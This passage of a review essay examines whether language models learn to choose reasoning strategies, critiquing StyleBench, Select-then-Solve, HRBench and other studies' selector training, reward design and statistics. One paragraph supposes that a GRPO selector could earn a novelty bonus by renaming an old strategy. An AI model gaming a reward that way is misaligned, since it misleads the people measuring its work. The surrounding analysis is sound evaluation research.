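where s*(x) is the label for problem x and E means the average over the training problems. The result is lower when the selector gives more probability to the labelled strategy. Suppose the selector can find nothing in the problems that predicts their labels. The best it can do is to give each strategy a probability equal to its share of the labels, which is about 58% for chain-of-draft and 4% for tree-of-thought. If it then outputs the most probable strategy, it picks chain-of-draft every time.

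A selector that finds useful clues still needs strong ones to choose tree-of-thought, because chain-of-draft has 13 times as many labels. A clue would have to be more than 13 times as common among the tree-of-thought problems as among the chain-of-draft problems to make tree-of-thought the better guess.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, reproduced this kind of collapse with controls that StyleBench lacks. They trained three routers to choose among four of Google's Gemma 4 models, labelling each question with the cheapest model that had answered it well. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of the questions. All three routers picked it almost every time, and their accuracy was 79.3% to 79.4%. The result was the same when Garg and Sagtani shuffled the labels, and also when they replaced the information about each question with random numbers, so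 a router could reach this accuracy without learning anything about the questions.

They then weighted the training so that all four labels counted equally. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router began to use the other models. It correctly identified 54.8% of the questions labelled for the largest model, 47.1% of those for the smallest, and 13.3% and 9.3% of those for the two in between. Garg and Sagtani take this as evidence that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak, because those four figures average about 31% and blind guessing would average 25%. This router used only simple features such as length and punctuation, so a language model might do better, but balancing the labels doesn't guarantee a good selector.

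Short training can add to the problem, and people usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why training on very unbalanced data tends to fit the majority first. The minority examples contribute little to each adjustment of the weights, so learning from them can take much longer. In one image-classification test, where the minority made up about 3% of the data, correcting a model that had fitted only the majority took an average of 469 further passes.

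A common precaution is to balance the labels before training. *MentorCollab* (2026) trained a selector to pick between text from a small model and text from a larger one. One label was much more common, so the researchers discarded examples of it at random until the ratio was about 1 to 1. Guo and colleagues write that they balanced their labels too, but their labels are not balanced, since one strategy has 58.28% of them and another has 4.49%. They may have balanced something else, such as the number of problems from each task.

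Label imbalance doesn't explain the whole pattern. Tree-of-thought was a rare label, but its share of the predictions was more than three times its share of the labels. The other three strategies together made up about 37% of the labels but at most 14 of the 300 predictions. A selector that simply favoured common labels would not do this. The 300 problems may have had a different mix of tasks from the training set, or Qwen-7B may have learned to associate tree-of-thought with a superficial feature of the wording.

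### What the SFT selector gained

A selector that uses chain-of-draft for 80.67% of problems can get different results from always using chain-of-draft only on the other 19.33%. It gains when its alternative succeeds where chain-of-draft would have failed, and loses in the reverse case. In the 300 predictions, the alternative was usually tree-of-thought, which is more likely to lose than gain because Qwen-7B-Instruct averages 47.8% with tree-of-thought across the five tasks and 54.0% with chain-of-draft.

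The revised version of the paper gives accuracy scores for an SFT selector and adds a selector trained with GRPO. The table compares them with a baseline that uses chain-of-draft, the best fixed strategy, for every task and another that uses whichever fixed strategy scored highest on each task.

| | AIME | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game of 24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-draft on everything | 25.6% | 81.2% | 92.8% | 22.8% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
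| Best fixed strategy for each task | 25.6% | 81.2% | 92.8% | 24.4% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| SFT selector | 24.6% | 79.4% | 92.6% | 21.6% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| GRPO selector | 27.6% | 83.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% | 54.2% | 58.8% |

The SFT selector scored 53.3% on average, 0.7 points below chain-of-draft alone. Picking strategies at random, in the proportions of the 300 predictions, would score about 53.0% on average. The two versions of the paper may not describe the same trained selector, but the average score gives no sign that the selector had learned which strategy suits which problem. Its largest gain over random choice was on LogiQA, where it scored 48.5% instead of about 45.7%, but with 500 problems a difference that small could be chance.

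### The reward for the GRPO selector

GRPO trains the selector on a reward instead of labels. Guo and colleagues define the reward for using strategy s on problem x and getting answer y as

r(x, s, y) = Acc(y, y*) − λC(y) + γ · 1[s is new and y is correct]

Acc(y, y*) measures accuracy by comparing the answer with the correct one, y*. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. C(y) is the number of tokens used, and λ is the penalty per token. The last term adds a bonus of γ only if the selector proposes a strategy outside the original five and the answer is correct.

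Guo and colleagues don't give values for λ or γ. The following example assumes a penalty of 0.0002 per token and a bonus of 0.2, with four attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | Accuracy | Token penalty | Bonus | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, right, 400 tokens | 1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.92 | +0.175 |
| Chain-of-draft, right, 150 tokens | 1 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.225 |
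| New strategy, right, 400 tokens | 1 | −0.08 | +0.2 | 1.12 | +0.375 |
| Sketch-of-thought, wrong, 150 tokens | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.775 |

The average reward is 0.745. The first three choices scored above it, so training would make the model more likely to choose them on similar problems and less likely to choose sketch-of-thought. The probability of choosing the new strategy would increase most, although it was no more accurate than chain-of-draft and used more tokens.

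The bonus can favour a less accurate strategy. Ignoring the token penalty, a new strategy that succeeds half the time would earn 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 on average, as much as one of the original five that succeeds 60% of the time. A model could also earn the bonus by renaming an old strategy, if the scoring checks only the name. The selector doesn't seem to have done this often, since it proposed new strategies in fewer than 3% of attempts on every task except the Game of 24.

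This reward makes it hard to compare GRPO with SFT. The labels for the first version's SFT selector favoured the shortest correct reply, while GRPO rewarded correct answers directly and penalised length separately. In the revised version, Guo and colleagues say only that they derived the SFT labels from the fixed-strategy results. If those labels followed the same rule, some of GRPO's advantage comes from a better objective. Training the SFT selector on balanced labels that reflected each strategy's reliability would make the comparison fairer.

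Reinforcement learning does not always prevent collapse either. The Thinkless project used it to train models to choose between a long chain of thought and a direct answer. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that in that project, ordinary GRPO nearly eliminated the long replies within 120 updates.

### Where GRPO's gain came from

GRPO's average of 58.8% is 4.8 points above chain-of-draft alone. Using sketch-of-thought for the Game of 24 and LogiQA, and chain-of-draft for everything else, would achieve some of that gain, with a score of 55.2% (see the table). A short program could apply this rule, because it only requires recognising which of five very different tasks a problem belongs to, without any judgement about the individual problem.

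That leaves about 3.7 points, and more than half of them come from the Game of 24, where GRPO scored 34.4%, ten points above the best fixed strategy. On the other four tasks, its lead was between 1.7 and 2.4 points. With 500 problems per task, a ten-point lead is well beyond what chance would usually produce, but a lead of about two points on any one task could easily be luck. Since GRPO led on all four of these tasks, there may still be a modest real improvement.

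Better choosing could in principle account for the ten points. Picking the right strategy for every puzzle would solve about 66% of them if the five strategies' successes were independent, but barely more than 24.4% if the strategies mostly solved the same puzzles. Guo and colleagues don't report the overlap. Even with little overlap, the model would have to predict which strategy will work from four numbers, because the rest of the prompt is the same for every puzzle. That seems a lot to expect of a model that solves fewer than a quarter of the puzzles with its best fixed strategy.

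New strategies are another possible source. The GRPO selector proposed a new strategy in about 12% of its Game of 24 attempts. In the published example, with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, it proposed "Pair-and-Target Search", which combines two numbers and then checks whether the rest can turn the result into 24. The model calculated 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

The model used new strategies in 12% of attempts, so they can't easily explain the whole gain. Suppose it used them on puzzles of average difficulty, where sketch-of-thought would have succeeded 24.4% of the time. The new strategies would then add about 3 points to the overall score if they succeeded half the time, and about 9 if they always succeeded. They could add more than that only if the model used them mainly on puzzles where sketch-of-thought would have failed.

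The example also makes it hard to separate choosing a strategy from solving the problem. The model's description of its strategy lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 as useful target values, which are exactly the divisors of 24. A model that writes this list has already started solving the problem, whereas one that picks "chain-of-thought" from a menu has not.

GRPO may also have made Qwen better at solving the puzzles, whatever strategy it used. The paper's equations seem to rule this out, because in them the selector and the solver have separate weights and only the selector's are trained. But in the published example, a single GRPO-trained model proposes a strategy and then uses it. If the same weights do both jobs and training rewards the whole reply, rewarding correct answers would improve the model's calculations as well as its choice of strategy.

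Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. In one, the original Qwen-7B-Instruct would carry out the trained selector's choices, which would show how much the choices alone affect accuracy. In the other, the GRPO-trained model would use chain-of-draft on every Game of 24 puzzle. A score well above 22.8% would show that training had improved its solving. Guo and colleagues don't report either test or how often the GRPO selector picked each of the original five strategies, so their results can't be used to separate better choosing from better solving.

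Guo and colleagues also leave some details of the evaluation unclear. They don't state whether they kept the GRPO training problems separate from the test problems. If the two sets overlapped, some of the gain could come from remembered solutions. They tested the fixed strategies with one reply to each of 500 problems, but two of the selectors' scores don't fit that method. GRPO's 94.5% on GSM8K would mean 472.5 correct answers, and the SFT selector's 48.5% on LogiQA would mean 242.5.

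### How the conclusion changed

The revised version no longer claims that the ability to choose emerges with size. It concludes that SFT collapses into shallow preferences, while GRPO improves control over strategy in Qwen-7B-Instruct. Guo and colleagues infer that "online credit assignment", in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is a more promising way to teach it to choose than "offline supervision", in which it learns from labels prepared in advance.

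In the first version, Guo and colleagues treated the ability to choose as something that comes with size. In the revised version, they treat it as something a medium-sized model can learn with the right training. They still attribute other abilities to size, including reliable reasoning, following format instructions and making good use of search. Their fixed-strategy experiments are at least relevant to those claims, which are about executing a strategy.

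Four of the five StyleBench researchers had also tried to get models to choose without training. In *Meta Thinker* (2025), a paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, they proposed a prompting method that lets a model select a strategy or make up a new one. They report that it improved both accuracy and token efficiency. The paper's summary includes no comparison between model sizes, so it does not support the emergence claim. In StyleBench, Guo and colleagues are cautious about this kind of method because it assumes researchers already know which strategies suit which problems.

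### What one model size can show

The failure of SFT at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence that choosing requires a larger model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same labels would also push it towards chain-of-draft. The larger model might find better clues in the problems and rely less on the most common label, but we can't tell from this experiment.

GRPO's success is evidence against a strict size threshold only to the extent that the gain came from better choosing. If it did, a model with 7 billion parameters can learn to choose strategies to some degree, and the earlier failure was a problem with the training. If the gain came from better solving, the result is almost no evidence about choosing at any size. Size could still matter in either case, since a larger model might gain more from the same training and a model with 500 million parameters might gain nothing.

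Claims about emergence usually concern abilities that a model has without specific training. Even if GRPO clearly taught a 7-billion-parameter model to choose well, that would not show whether a 72-billion-parameter model chooses well simply because it is larger.

Guo and colleagues could have tested this with the five Qwen models they already had. They could have asked each model to choose a strategy before any training and again after the same training, then compared its choices with an answer key based on its own results under each strategy.

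## Do larger models choose better when asked?

Several groups have run the self-selection test that StyleBench lacks. *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, and it also compares a stronger model with a weaker one.

### Meta-Reasoning Prompting

Meta-Reasoning Prompting gives the model descriptions of seven strategies and tells it to rate how well each suits the problem, from 1 to 7, then use the one it rated highest. In the published example, the model had to make 24 from 1, 2, 4 and 7. It gave tree-of-thought a 6 for exploring many combinations, chain-of-thought a 3, and SimToM, a strategy for working out what people in a story believe, a 1.

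Gao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including GSM8K, the Game of 24, answering questions about characters' beliefs and making code easier to read. Several of the paper's averages don't match its scores for individual tasks, so the averages below are recalculated from those scores.

| | Mean of the seven strategies | Best fixed strategy | Model's own choice | Best strategy for each task |
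|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 59.0 |

When GPT-4 chose its own strategy, it scored 3.6 points higher than with its best fixed strategy, tree-of-thought, out of a possible gain of 8.1 points. GPT-3.5 could have gained nearly as much, 6.9 points, but it scored 2.9 points below its best fixed strategy and only about 2 points above picking at random. Gao and colleagues conclude that meta-reasoning improves as models become more powerful.

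The result fits that conclusion, but two models are very little evidence for it. Gao and colleagues present this as a comparison of model sizes without giving either model's parameter count, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in training. The choice may also have been unusually easy. The strategy descriptions came from the abstracts of the papers that introduced the strategies, and the abstract of *Tree of Thoughts* reports the method's success on the Game of 24. If the description kept that sentence, the model could see which strategy to use on one of the seven tasks. GPT-4 solved 31% of those puzzles when it chose its own strategy, compared with 41% when it always used tree-of-thought and at most 17% with any other strategy, so it probably picked tree-of-thought for most of them but not all.

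### Six strategies and four models

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-Solve*, ran a much larger test, with six strategies. Two of them, answering directly and chain-of-thought, use a single request and no tools. The other four can search the web and run Python code:

- ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- Plan-Execute writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Reflection answers, criticises the answer and revises it, up to three times.
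- ReCode writes a program with unfinished parts and then fills them in.

The models were GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Only the last has its size in its name, about 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active. The 761 problems came from ten benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, general knowledge, web research and customer-service procedures. The plan was to run every model on every problem with every strategy, and about 18,000 of the 18,264 runs finished.

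The best strategy varied widely between benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions often require looking things up, ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, chain-of-thought lowered the model's score from 85% to 70%.

An oracle beat the best fixed strategy by 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 24.1 points for Qwen3-30B. (Zhou and colleagues report an average gap of 17.1 points for the four models, but the gaps they list average 19.3.) An oracle also gets credit for lucky successes, so *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) suggests a stricter oracle that credits an option only if it succeeds twice. Zhou and colleagues ran each strategy once, so some of their gap is probably due to luck.

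They then tested self-selection without giving the models any examples of good choices. They also trained a router for each model on 532 of the problems. The router used a numerical summary of each problem's text and 22 simple features, such as the problem's length and source benchmark. The scores below are for the other 229 problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Best fixed strategy | Self-selection | Trained router | Oracle |
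|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 62.4% | 60.3% or 67.1% | 64.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 55.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.8% | 50.7% | 42.4% | 54.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.9% | 32.8% | 27.5% | 32.8% | 56.8% |

The router averaged 53.1%, 2.8 points above the best fixed strategy, which closed about 15% of the gap between that strategy and the oracle. Zhou and colleagues report higher figures, 26% on average and 37% for Gemini, because they measure the gap from the direct answer instead of the best fixed strategy. A simpler router that used only the 22 features averaged 52.1%. Zhou and colleagues say such routers amount to a majority vote for each benchmark, so most of the gain came from recognising which benchmark a question belonged to.

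### What each model chose

Zhou and colleagues also report how often each model and each router picked each strategy.

| Model | Chosen by | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Plan-Execute | ReCode | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | itself | 65.1% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| | router | 65.9% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | itself | 72.1% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
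| | router | 73.4% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | itself | 21.4% | 10.9% | 42.4% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 0% |
| | router | 58.9% | 19.7% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | itself | 16.6% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 0% |
| | router | 47.2% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

The two Qwen models favoured ReAct, and Zhou and colleagues found that these models picked strategies with tools even for general-knowledge questions they could have answered directly. Zhou and colleagues also criticise GPT-5 for choosing the direct answer too often (65.1% of the time), but the router for GPT-5 chose it slightly more often. The router is a poor standard anyway, because it was trained to pick the cheapest strategy that solved each problem. When a direct answer works, it is usually the cheapest, so a high share of direct answers partly reflects the preference for low cost.

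A fairer test compares a model's choices with the same mixture of strategies assigned at random. For Qwen3-Max, random assignment would solve about 48% of the full set of 761 problems, whereas the model solved 42.4% of the test problems. For Qwen3-30B, the figures are about 30% and 27.5%. The two sets of problems differ slightly, but neither model shows any sign of matching strategies to problems.

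Qwen3-Max may have chosen badly because it misjudged its own abilities. Writing a program seems a reasonable way to approach a contest mathematics problem, and GPT-5 solved 88.3% of the AIME problems with ReCode. Qwen3-Max solved only 1.7% of them with ReCode, compared with 58.3% directly. It chose ReCode for more than a fifth of the test problems. If many of those were mathematical, the choice greatly lowered its accuracy, though it would not have harmed GPT-5's. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues don't break down the choices by benchmark.

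### Two scores for GPT-5

The paper's main claim about self-selection is that it works only for GPT-5. The text reports that GPT-5 scored 67.1% when it chose its own strategies and 60.3% when it answered directly. However, the appendix table also lists 60.3% for self-selection, so by that figure choosing gained nothing. According to the text, self-selection always trails the trained router, which scored 64.2%. This is consistent with the table's 60.3% but not with the text's 67.1%.

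The difference between the two GPT-5 scores is unlikely to be a single typing error, because the average self-selection score for the four models also differs, from 48.4% in the text to 46.7% in the table. Each average is correct for the GPT-5 score given with it. The figures for how often GPT-5 chose to answer directly also conflict, with 65.1% in the table of shares and 100% in the caption to a chart of the same data. If GPT-5 always answered directly, its self-selection score would equal its direct-answer score, 60.3%.

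The paper may therefore combine two runs, an early one in which GPT-5 always answered directly and a later one in which it varied its choices and did better. The higher score, 67.1%, isn't possible with 229 problems (153 right answers would be 66.8% and 154 would be 67.2%). It is possible with 228, so one unfinished problem would explain it. Zhou and colleagues would have to publish the results for each problem to settle which score is right.

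If GPT-5 scored 67.1% when choosing its own strategy, it beat its best fixed strategy by 4.7 points, which is some of the better evidence that a strong model can choose for itself. If it scored 60.3%, it finished 2.1 points below its best fixed strategy, and Gemini-3-Flash is the only one of the four models that did better by choosing, by 1.3 points.

Among the other three models, the effect of self-selection doesn't follow the order of strength either. Qwen3-30B, the weakest model, scored 2.6 points higher when it chose its own strategy than when it answered directly, while the much stronger Qwen3-Max scored 7.4 points lower. The paper describes both as falling below their baselines, but Qwen3-30B fell below only its best fixed strategy. With 229 problems, the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. Qwen3-30B's gain is six problems and Gemini's is three, so either could easily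 be chance. Qwen3-Max's loss of 17 problems is harder to attribute to chance.

### Do strategies help weak models or strong ones?

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that structured strategies compensate for a model's weaknesses, so weaker models gain more from them. This seems to contradict StyleBench, where search helped only the large models on hard problems.

Their most striking example is HumanEval, where chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-30B's score from 18% to 64% and lowered GPT-5's by 15 points. However, Qwen3-30B scored 96% on the same problems with ReCode, so it could write the programs. The prompts told the models to put their final answer in a box, which is awkward for a program, and the scoring may have missed many of Qwen3-30B's direct answers. A similar problem must explain at least one other score, Qwen3-Max's 10% with Reflection on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing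 would score 25%.

The mathematics example is even weaker. The paper reports that on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the best strategy beat the direct answer by 23 points for Qwen3-30B but did not beat it for GPT-5. But the paper's results table lists the direct answer as Qwen3-30B's best strategy, at 42%, and shows chain-of-thought lowering the model's score to 15%.

HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, supports the claim better. The best strategy added 21 points for Qwen3-30B and 8 for GPT-5. The order is reversed on GAIA, where ReAct added 16 points for Qwen3-30B, 26 for Gemini, 38 for Qwen3-Max and 44 for GPT-5.

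Tools probably explain much of the difference from StyleBench. A web search can supply a missing fact to any model that can write a sensible query and read the results. StyleBench's search strategies use only what the model itself produces. Many of Zhou and colleagues' problems are hard because the model lacks information, while the Game of 24 is hard because there are so many combinations to try.

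The two studies also tested different ranges of models. Qwen3-30B is the weakest of Zhou and colleagues' four models, but by total parameter count it would belong to StyleBench's large group. Both findings could be true if the benefit of a strategy first rises with ability and then falls. A very weak model would be unable to carry out the strategy, a somewhat stronger one would benefit from it, and a very strong one would solve the problem without it. Neither study tested the full range on the same tasks, so this remains a hypothesis.

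### Choosing whether to think

Most of the 2026 studies that compare self-selection across model sizes offer a simpler choice, between writing a long chain of thought before the answer ("thinking") and answering without one. Many recent models can do both. This choice is only a small part of strategy selection, but the score is easy to interpret because it can be compared with the scores from using the same mode on every question.

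*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. It asked for the choice in two ways. In the first, the prompt told the model to judge the problem's difficulty and think as much as it needed, all in one reply. In the second, the model classified the problem in a separate request, and the researchers then ran the model in the mode it had picked. The options included a middle level of thinking as well as the two extremes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the averages given in the paper are ten points lower than the model's benchmark scores imply, so the table uses averages calculated from those scores.

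| Model | Always thinking | No or minimal thinking | Choice within the reply | Choice in a separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9% | 52.4% | 57.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.4% | 24.5% | 32.9% | 29.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 27.0% | 46.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 67.4% | 63.7% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1 trillion) | 73.9% | 72.3% | 80.8% | 77.8% |

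Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger of the two models chose better. When the models chose within the reply, the 2-billion-parameter model finished 5.5 points below its better fixed mode, and the 9-billion-parameter model finished 5.2 points above it. The two largest models also gained about 7 points each. But GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, both larger than Qwen3.5-9B, lost 3.5 and 5.2 points. The pattern of gains and losses was the same when the models chose in a separate request.

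The losses of the two middle models may be due more to the gap between their modes than to poor judgement. GPT-OSS-20B scores 12 points lower at its minimal level of thinking, and Seed-OSS-36B scores more than 24 points lower, so they lose a lot of accuracy when they underestimate a problem. For the two largest models, the modes differ by less than 4 points. The prompts also included an instruction to save effort on simple problems, and GPT-OSS-20B cut its average reply from 19,700 tokens to 4,000. Following that instruction may have reduced its accuracy.

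Qwen3.5-2B had the opposite problem. Its best policy was almost never to think, however hard the problem. When it always thought, its replies averaged 26,600 tokens, near the cap of 32,768, so many were probably cut off. When it could choose within the reply how much to think, it wrote even more, averaging 29,200 tokens. The prompt recommended long thinking for complex problems, but that helps only if the model can finish its reply within the cap.

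The prompt that offers the choice can also affect the model's accuracy, apart from the choice itself. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3.5-9B scored 54.5% with thinking, 53.0% without it, and 63.1% when it chose within the reply. But it scored 69.7% in the no-thinking mode when Ning and colleagues added the sketch-of-thought instructions. Those instructions added almost 17 points with no choice of mode, so part of the 9-point gain from choosing may come from the prompt's wording. Having the model choose in a separate request largely avoids this problem, and Qwen3.5-9B then gained less than 2 points on average.

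The six models come from five families, so differences in training could also explain the ranking, as in StyleBench. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which examined 19 open models on a different task, the type of reasoning training explained about 59% of the variation in how the models drew inferences, while model size explained about 15%.

Two studies each compared models from a single family. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models judge which of two answers to a question was better. Before each judgement, they asked the model for a one-word answer on whether it needed to turn on its reasoning mode. The 1.7-billion-parameter model answered yes 99.91% of the time, the 4-billion 99.51% and the 8-billion 99.88%. Letting the models choose therefore gave the same accuracy as always reasoning, and used 6 to 19 times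 as much computation as never reasoning.

These results do not suggest that selectivity increases with size, but the question gave the models little reason to be selective. It did not mention the extra computation that reasoning requires, and reasoning raised average accuracy by between 4.5 and 8.3 points, so saying yes nearly every time would be a good strategy if only accuracy mattered. The range of sizes is also narrow. *PACE* (2026), which asked models how many actions to plan at a time, reports cases where a fixed number matched or beat the model's own choice.

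In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes within one family. They asked three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen whether each problem required thinking. The table shows how often each model chose to skip thinking and, in brackets, the change in accuracy compared with always thinking.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.3% (−7.9) | 12.0% (−2.0) | 55.6% (−2.1) |
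| 7 billion | 37.1% (−1.0) | 26.6% (−3.0) | 20.7% (−8.6) |
| 32 billion | 37.1% (−0.1) | 39.4% (+0.4) | 0.5% (0.0) |

Larger models make more sensible choices. The smallest model skipped thinking on more than half of the graduate-level science questions but on only 12% of the competition mathematics problems. The largest skipped it on more than a third of the problems in both mathematics sets and almost never on the science questions.

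The accuracy figures are less informative because the largest model scored about the same on GSM8K without thinking (95.9%) as with it (95.8%). Its replies were also nearly as long without thinking. Tan and colleagues suggest that reasoning had become so ingrained in the model that it resumed even when the prompt marked the thinking as finished.

Comparing the two smaller models with random skipping shows whether they skipped thinking on the right problems. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model had skipped thinking on a random 59.3% of GSM8K problems, it would have lost about 7.7 points, and it actually lost 7.9. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than random on the two mathematics sets but worse on GPQA, where it lost 8.6 points and random skipping would have lost about 5.9. The larger models in this family seem to be better at telling which kinds of test are hard, but there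 is little sign that the 7-billion-parameter model can tell which problems within a test need more thought. The 32-billion-parameter model might be able to, but its two modes are too similar for these scores to show it.

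## Do models change strategy to fit the problem without being told to?

People usually give a model a problem without a list of strategies, and the model settles on an approach as it writes. Some researchers have therefore studied how models approach problems without being told which strategy to use, and whether the approach changes with the problem.

A model may change strategy in response to whatever makes one strategy work better than another, which is real adaptation. Or prompts with a certain look may simply trigger a certain kind of answer. These explanations are hard to tell apart on everyday problems because problems that look alike usually need similar treatment. An experiment can separate them by changing what a problem requires while keeping its appearance almost the same.

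### Testing pairs and eliminating pairs

Hu and colleagues devised a puzzle, the Variable Attribution Task, that resembles a box of switches. Suppose the box has four switches, A to D, and a lamp that lights only when two particular switches are both on. Someone tries three settings.

| Trial | A | B | C | D | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | off | lit |
| 2 | on | on | off | off | dark |
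| 3 | off | on | on | on | dark |

One strategy is to test the six possible pairs in turn. A and B fit the first trial but not the second, where both are on and the lamp is dark. A and C fit all three trials, so they are the answer. The other strategy is to go through the trials and eliminate pairs. The first trial rules out the three pairs that include D, because the lamp is lit while D is off. The second rules out A and B, and the third rules out B and C, which leaves A and C. Testing requires tracking only one pair at a time, while eliminating requires tracking every pair that is still possible.

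Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 of these puzzles, 300 for each of ten logical rules. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 variables, and 16 variables make 120 pairs. The four models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. R1 and the Thinking version are reasoning models.

With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they shifted towards elimination, including the two models without reasoning training. Hu and colleagues used a regression to predict the strategy from the numbers of pairs and trials. Around the average puzzle, each doubling of the number of pairs roughly doubled the odds of elimination (if the logarithm in their formula is the natural one), while each extra trial lowered the odds by about 14%. More variables and more trials both make the prompt longer, so a habit of eliminating whenever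 the prompt is long would not explain their opposite effects.

The regression fits poorly, however, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16. This measure ranges from 0, when the predictors don't help, to 1, when they predict every case perfectly, though it is usually lower than the R² of ordinary regression. The number of pairs alone gives 0.147, so the number of trials adds very little. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the logical rule, which the regression leaves out, and some from the language model that classified the solutions. That model agreed with human labels 86% of the time, but only the two reasoning models' solutions were checked. Random classification errors would blur the shift, while a tendency to mislabel longer solutions as elimination would exaggerate it.

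The best evidence of adaptation is that the models' strategy varied with the rule. Under the XOR rule, the lamp lights when exactly one of the two switches is on, and under XNOR it lights when both are on or both are off. The DeepSeek models shifted less towards elimination under these rules, and the Qwen models almost never used it, however many variables there were. Hu and colleagues explain that trials rule out pairs more slowly under these rules, so elimination is not worth the effort.

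That explanation doesn't quite work, because the list of possible pairs shrinks faster under XOR. With 16 switches, eight of them on, a single trial leaves an average of about 77 of the 120 pairs if the lamp needs both switches, but only about 60 under XOR. The XOR list is harder to keep track of, though. When the lamp needs both switches and lights up, the solver can cross out all eight switches that were off. Under XOR, a trial rules out pairs but no individual switch. The models may therefore have avoided elimination where it takes the most bookkeeping, which would still be a sensible adaptation. They may also have written out more of the familiar kind of deduction because their training data contained more of it.

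It is also unclear whether the shift improved the results. The reasoning models were almost always right under every rule, while the other two became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the number of variables grew. Hu and colleagues don't compare the two strategies' accuracy on the same puzzles. They could have checked whether the models chose well by telling each model to solve every puzzle once with each strategy.

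The experiment cannot show an effect of size. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, as do the two Qwen models, so each pair differs only in training. The DeepSeek models are larger than the Qwen models, but they also come from a different developer. All four are large by total parameter count. Hu and colleagues call the behaviour emergent, meaning that it appeared without any reward for saving computation. They did not test whether small models lack it.

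### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each, so that it looked much the same but no longer required seeing through a trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday simply because a night has passed.

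Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults at Princeton University answered six questions each, three of each kind. Another language model marked the models' answers and classified each as literal or inventive, meaning that it relied on a trick or an unusual reading. Its judgements agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240.

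| | Real riddles solved | Look-alikes solved | Inventive answers to look-alikes | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% | 27% |
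| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% | |

The models did much better on the real riddles, and people did much better on the look-alikes. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it was similar for both groups, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people. Inventive answers caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the look-alikes.

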